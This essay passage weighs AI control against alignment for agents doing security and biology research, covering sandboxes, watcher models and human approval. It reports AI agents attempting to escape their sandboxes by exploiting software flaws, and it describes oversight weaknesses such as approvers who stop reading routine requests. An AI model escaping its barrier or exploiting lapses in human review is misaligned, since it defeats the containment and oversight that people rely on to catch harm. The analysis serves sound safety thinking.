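The case in favour is that an AI system could work under the kind of limits that institutions already use to get safe work from imperfect people. A bank doesn't need every clerk to be honest, because no clerk can move a large sum alone. The AI system could run in a closed environment with only the tools it needs, while a different model watches it and a person approves the few steps that could do serious harm. Under this approach, which researchers call AI control, the system doesn't need good values as long as it can't do much damage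 before somebody notices.

Checking catches many ordinary mistakes, which gives this argument some support. Maier reports that in the first laboratory of the 936-agent experiment, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Refusing to use such systems also carries a risk. If maintainers wait for a perfectly reliable agent, their software will still have its flaws when an attacker searches it with a less careful agent.

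The case against is strongest in cybersecurity. A closed environment is made of software, and an agent that is good at finding software flaws may find one in its own barrier. The escape attempts that led to OpenAI's pause in September were of this kind. Barriers that contained one generation of models may therefore fail with the next, and the developer may find out only when an agent gets through.

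A failure that is rare per task can happen often when an agent runs many tasks. If an agent does something seriously harmful in one task out of 100,000, a scientist who gives it ten tasks a day probably wouldn't see it happen in ten years, but a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day would see it about every ten days. Human approval may not help much at that volume, because people who approve hundreds of routine requests tend to stop reading them.

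Better alignment reduces the risk from the AI system doing the research, but it doesn't remove the original dual-use problem, because the results can still be misused. A system that follows every instruction will produce an accurate list of unrepaired flaws, which is dangerous if someone steals it. If the person giving the instructions is the attacker, the system's obedience increases the danger.

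How well people can control an AI system depends on the task. In biology, they can keep an imperfect system away from the physical step. The system can propose a DNA sequence, and a scientist and a DNA supplier then decide separately whether to make it. That protection disappears if a laboratory lets the system place orders and run experiments unsupervised, so the case for human approval is strongest for those steps.

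In software, an agent can study a copy of the image library on a computer with no network connection, and a maintainer can carry its findings out. The maintainer still has to check its repairs before using them, but if the agent ignores an instruction, it can't reach anyone else's system. A modestly aligned system is good enough for this work. A hospital shouldn't let one test its live network unsupervised, because the test requires a connection, the agent may affect machines that patients depend on, and a shortcut could do harm before anyone reads the log.
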